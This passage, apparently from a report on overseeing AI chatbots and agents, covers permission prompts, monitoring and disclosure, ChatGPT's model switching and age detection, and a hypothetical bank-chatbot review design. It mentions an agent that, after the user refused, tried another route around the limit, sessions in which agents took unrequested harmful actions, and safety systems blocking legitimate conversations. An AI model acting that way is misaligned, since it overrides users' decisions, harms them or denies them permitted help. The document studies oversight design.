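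Refusing an agent's requests doesn't always work either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who may see dozens of permission requests a day. A bank customer who sees one a month will probably read it more carefully. But replacing these requests with automated monitoring can leave users with less control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to asking the user was often a language-model monitor that users could barely influence, if at all.

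### Do people say less when someone may read it?

People may confide in a chatbot because they think no person is listening. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites a study by Lucas and colleagues, who found that people reveal personal details more readily to an agent run by a machine than to one run by a human. If so, a notice that staff may read conversations could make users less open.

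Other results are less clear. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* compared a chatbot, a person communicating by computer and a person in the room, with 373 participants. The groups' average scores on the main measure were 4.44, 4.52 and 4.76, and the first comparison found no statistically significant difference. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some people felt closer to a chatbot that remembered them, while others were uneasy that it had kept their answers. These studies varied who was listening or what the chatbot remembered, and didn't test monitoring.

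Many users speak freely without knowing who could see their words. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), only 25% of respondents knew that the government can subpoena chats. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026), the survey sampled 1,944 US adults, and 32% of the AI users among them had told a chatbot something they kept from people close to them. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites research showing that many users wrongly think health-privacy law protects their chats.

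Surveys disagree about whether privacy concerns make people use AI less. Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, based on more than 1,000 respondents, found that 39.9% of users suspected companies of saving or reviewing chats, yet 65.8% of people said privacy concerns would not make them use AI less. But Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* reports that 43% of respondents had stopped using ChatGPT over privacy. Malwarebytes sells privacy products, and the figures from both surveys are self-reported, so none of them is good evidence of what users do.

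Interviews help explain why worried users might keep using chatbots. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most didn't know what happened to their information, but none wanted to stop using the chatbots, and several felt they had nowhere else to turn. Other users change provider. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), several participants chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated privacy protections.

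Two further results come from studies of other kinds of surveillance and may not apply to chatbots. The magazine *Reason* describes a study by Elizabeth Stoycheff of government monitoring online. People who considered the monitoring necessary were less likely to comment, even when they thought most others shared their opinion. Tech Policy Press' *The risks of the observer effect from being watched by AI* describes research on social media in which some people who knew about the monitoring posted less often and expressed fewer emotions.

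None of these studies ran the most direct test, which is to tell a random half of a chatbot's users that staff may read flagged conversations, then compare what the two halves disclose and how many return. The result would matter most for users in crisis. If a monitor detects 90% of users who mention suicidal thoughts, but a notice stops one in five from mentioning them, the monitor will detect only 72% of those who would have mentioned them without the notice.

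### ChatGPT's switch to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that can move a sensitive or emotional message to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that ChatGPT would reveal the active model only when asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the switching off, and quoted one who called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater".

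Some users complained that chatbots had become less useful. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who said that safety updates were blocking conversations they had held safely for months. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports similar anger about lost choice, but mainly over OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so safety monitoring does not account for all of it.

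In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by main topic. Of the 57,419 posts it could interpret, 7.9% were about switching, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved, and 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Only 2.3% were about alternatives, but people who left without posting wouldn't appear in the sample.

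The hashtag attracted people who already wanted to keep GPT-4o, so these percentages don't describe ordinary users. The Decoder similarly says that the OpenAI forum on Reddit, where users also protested, attracts unusually engaged users, while OpenAI designed the switching for a much broader audience.

A low error rate could still affect many conversations. If the system switched every message with signs of suicidal thoughts (about 0.05% of the total, by OpenAI's estimate) and 1% of the rest, it would switch about 20 messages without such signs for every message with them. This might be acceptable if the second model were just as useful, but the protesters deny that it is. Notifying users of each switch would answer the complaint about secrecy, though it might make someone in distress feel singled out.

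### Adults in teen mode

ChatGPT also estimates whether users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may use the topics they discuss, the times of day they chat and how long the account has existed. It can move an account to ChatGPT for Teens even if the user has given an adult date of birth. The teen version restricts violent or romantic roleplay, among other things.

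OpenAI gives no error rate for its age detection, and the reports of mistakes are anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* says that "more than a few" adult subscribers ended up in the teen version after the rollout in January 2026. Even a 1% error rate would affect one million of every 100 million adult users.

Adults mistaken for minors can lose some privacy as well as access. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* promises them a "fast, simple way" to restore full access. They send a live selfie or an identity document, and in Italy possibly both, to an outside company, Persona, which deletes them within seven days. OpenAI never receives the image, only a date of birth or an estimate of age. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar said they would rather cancel their subscription than send a selfie.

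The protection that burdens adults in this way is also incomplete. Fowler (2026) describes the Common Sense Media tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, spent 15 minutes discussing harming herself without triggering an alert. Other conversations lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert. Some of the other safeguards worked. Better age prediction wouldn't have fixed the missing alerts, because the accounts were already linked to parents.

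### Designs that keep the chatbot useful

The most promising way to reduce these costs is to match review to how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could reverse it. The cost rule for escalation already implies this, since a reversible error does less harm. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system for medication instructions that sends the text to a person if, for example, the dose contradicts the medication data or a safety warning is missing. The paper reports no user study.

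Anthropic's auto mode similarly concentrates on actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model graded the harm. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap.

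The public broadly supports stricter review for serious decisions. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports that 55% of Americans definitely wouldn't let AI decide on their job application without human review, while 28% would definitely or probably let it negotiate a major purchase.

This design fails when a dangerous action looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script, which may contain any code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research warning that permissions people set in advance may not fit later situations. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users whether they could undo an action. That would be more helpful than the bare "Allow this action?" that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found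 in some products.

With a cancellation period, the chatbot accepts the request, sends a notice and waits before acting, so the customer can change their mind without answering several confirmation requests. None of the studies cited here measured how many mistakes people catch this way. A cancellation period fails if the customer doesn't see the notice, or if waiting causes harm, as when rent is due that day.

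Retrospective review doesn't make customers wait, and it can reveal errors that don't show up in performance figures, as it did with the customer-support agent described earlier. It fails when the harm is already done, as with wrong tablets, or when the deployer can no longer contact the customer.

When a case needs a person, giving the employee the chatbot conversation spares the customer from explaining everything again. Cognizant's *How to time the chatbot-to-human handoff* (2026) recommends adding a short summary, but this is a consultancy's advice, without measurements. A summary can also repeat the chatbot's mistake, and an employee who reads "return refused, period expired" may never check the policy. The employee should see the whole conversation and the original records, except for private details they don't need.

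The last design is a visible way to reach a person, which lets customers leave a chatbot that isn't helping. In Airbnb's live trial, transfers to staff hardly changed when the chatbot offered them far less often, so customers who wanted staff may have reached them anyway. This option doesn't help customers who don't know the chatbot's answer is wrong, or who reach an employee without the authority to change it.

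Cognizant would also transfer long-standing or high-value customers to a person sooner, even when the chatbot could help them. That may make commercial sense, but a customer in debt may need a person more urgently than a customer with several savings accounts. Cognizant also suggests watching for angry language, which could leave polite customers stuck with the chatbot for longer.

### A balance, a fee and a closed account

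In this hypothetical example, one bank chatbot handles all three of the requests below. Nobody has tested this combination on bank customers.

| | Balance query | Waiver of a £30 fee | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | Customer spends money they don't have | Customer wrongly pays £30 | Wages and bills go astray |
| Before the decision takes effect | Software compares the answer with the account record | Software applies the waiver rules | One clear confirmation; employee review if there are warning signs |
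| Cancellation period | None | None | Seven days |
| Afterwards | Small random sample | Larger sample, mostly refusals | Employee checks every closure |
| Route to a person | Always visible | Shown beside any refusal | Shown in the chat and in the notice |

When a customer asks for their balance, the chatbot should identify them as usual and then answer immediately. It shouldn't ask for another confirmation, because there is no action to confirm. The answer should include the time of the balance and any pending payments, because a balance that matches the bank's records can still mislead someone about to pay a bill.

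The fee waiver needs little prior review. If a review costs £5 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, approving each refusal in advance is worthwhile only if more than about 21% of refusals are wrong. The bank should instead sample decisions afterwards, mainly refusals, because its accounts will show excessive waivers but not customers who gave up. If the customer asks for a person, the employee should receive the chat, the fee record and the current rules, and be allowed to refund the £30.

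Closing the account is harder to undo. The chatbot should list the regular payments that will stop and ask where to send the remaining money. During the seven days, the account keeps working and the customer can cancel. The bank should send the notice to contact details it held before the request, in case an impostor has just changed them. If the address has changed recently, or the customer mentions pressure from someone else, the bank should send the whole conversation to a specialist before the closure takes effect.

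A seven-day wait before closing an account could be dangerous for a customer whose abusive partner is emptying it. The bank can offer to freeze withdrawals at once, since it can reverse a freeze, and close the account later. It should not use the waiting period to pester customers into staying.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority separately for each type of action. Reporting ten thousand balances correctly would therefore not justify letting the chatbot close accounts without a person involved. The bank would need evidence from closures, including how often customers cancelled them and why. If nobody cancels, the bank should call a few customers to ask whether they saw the notice.
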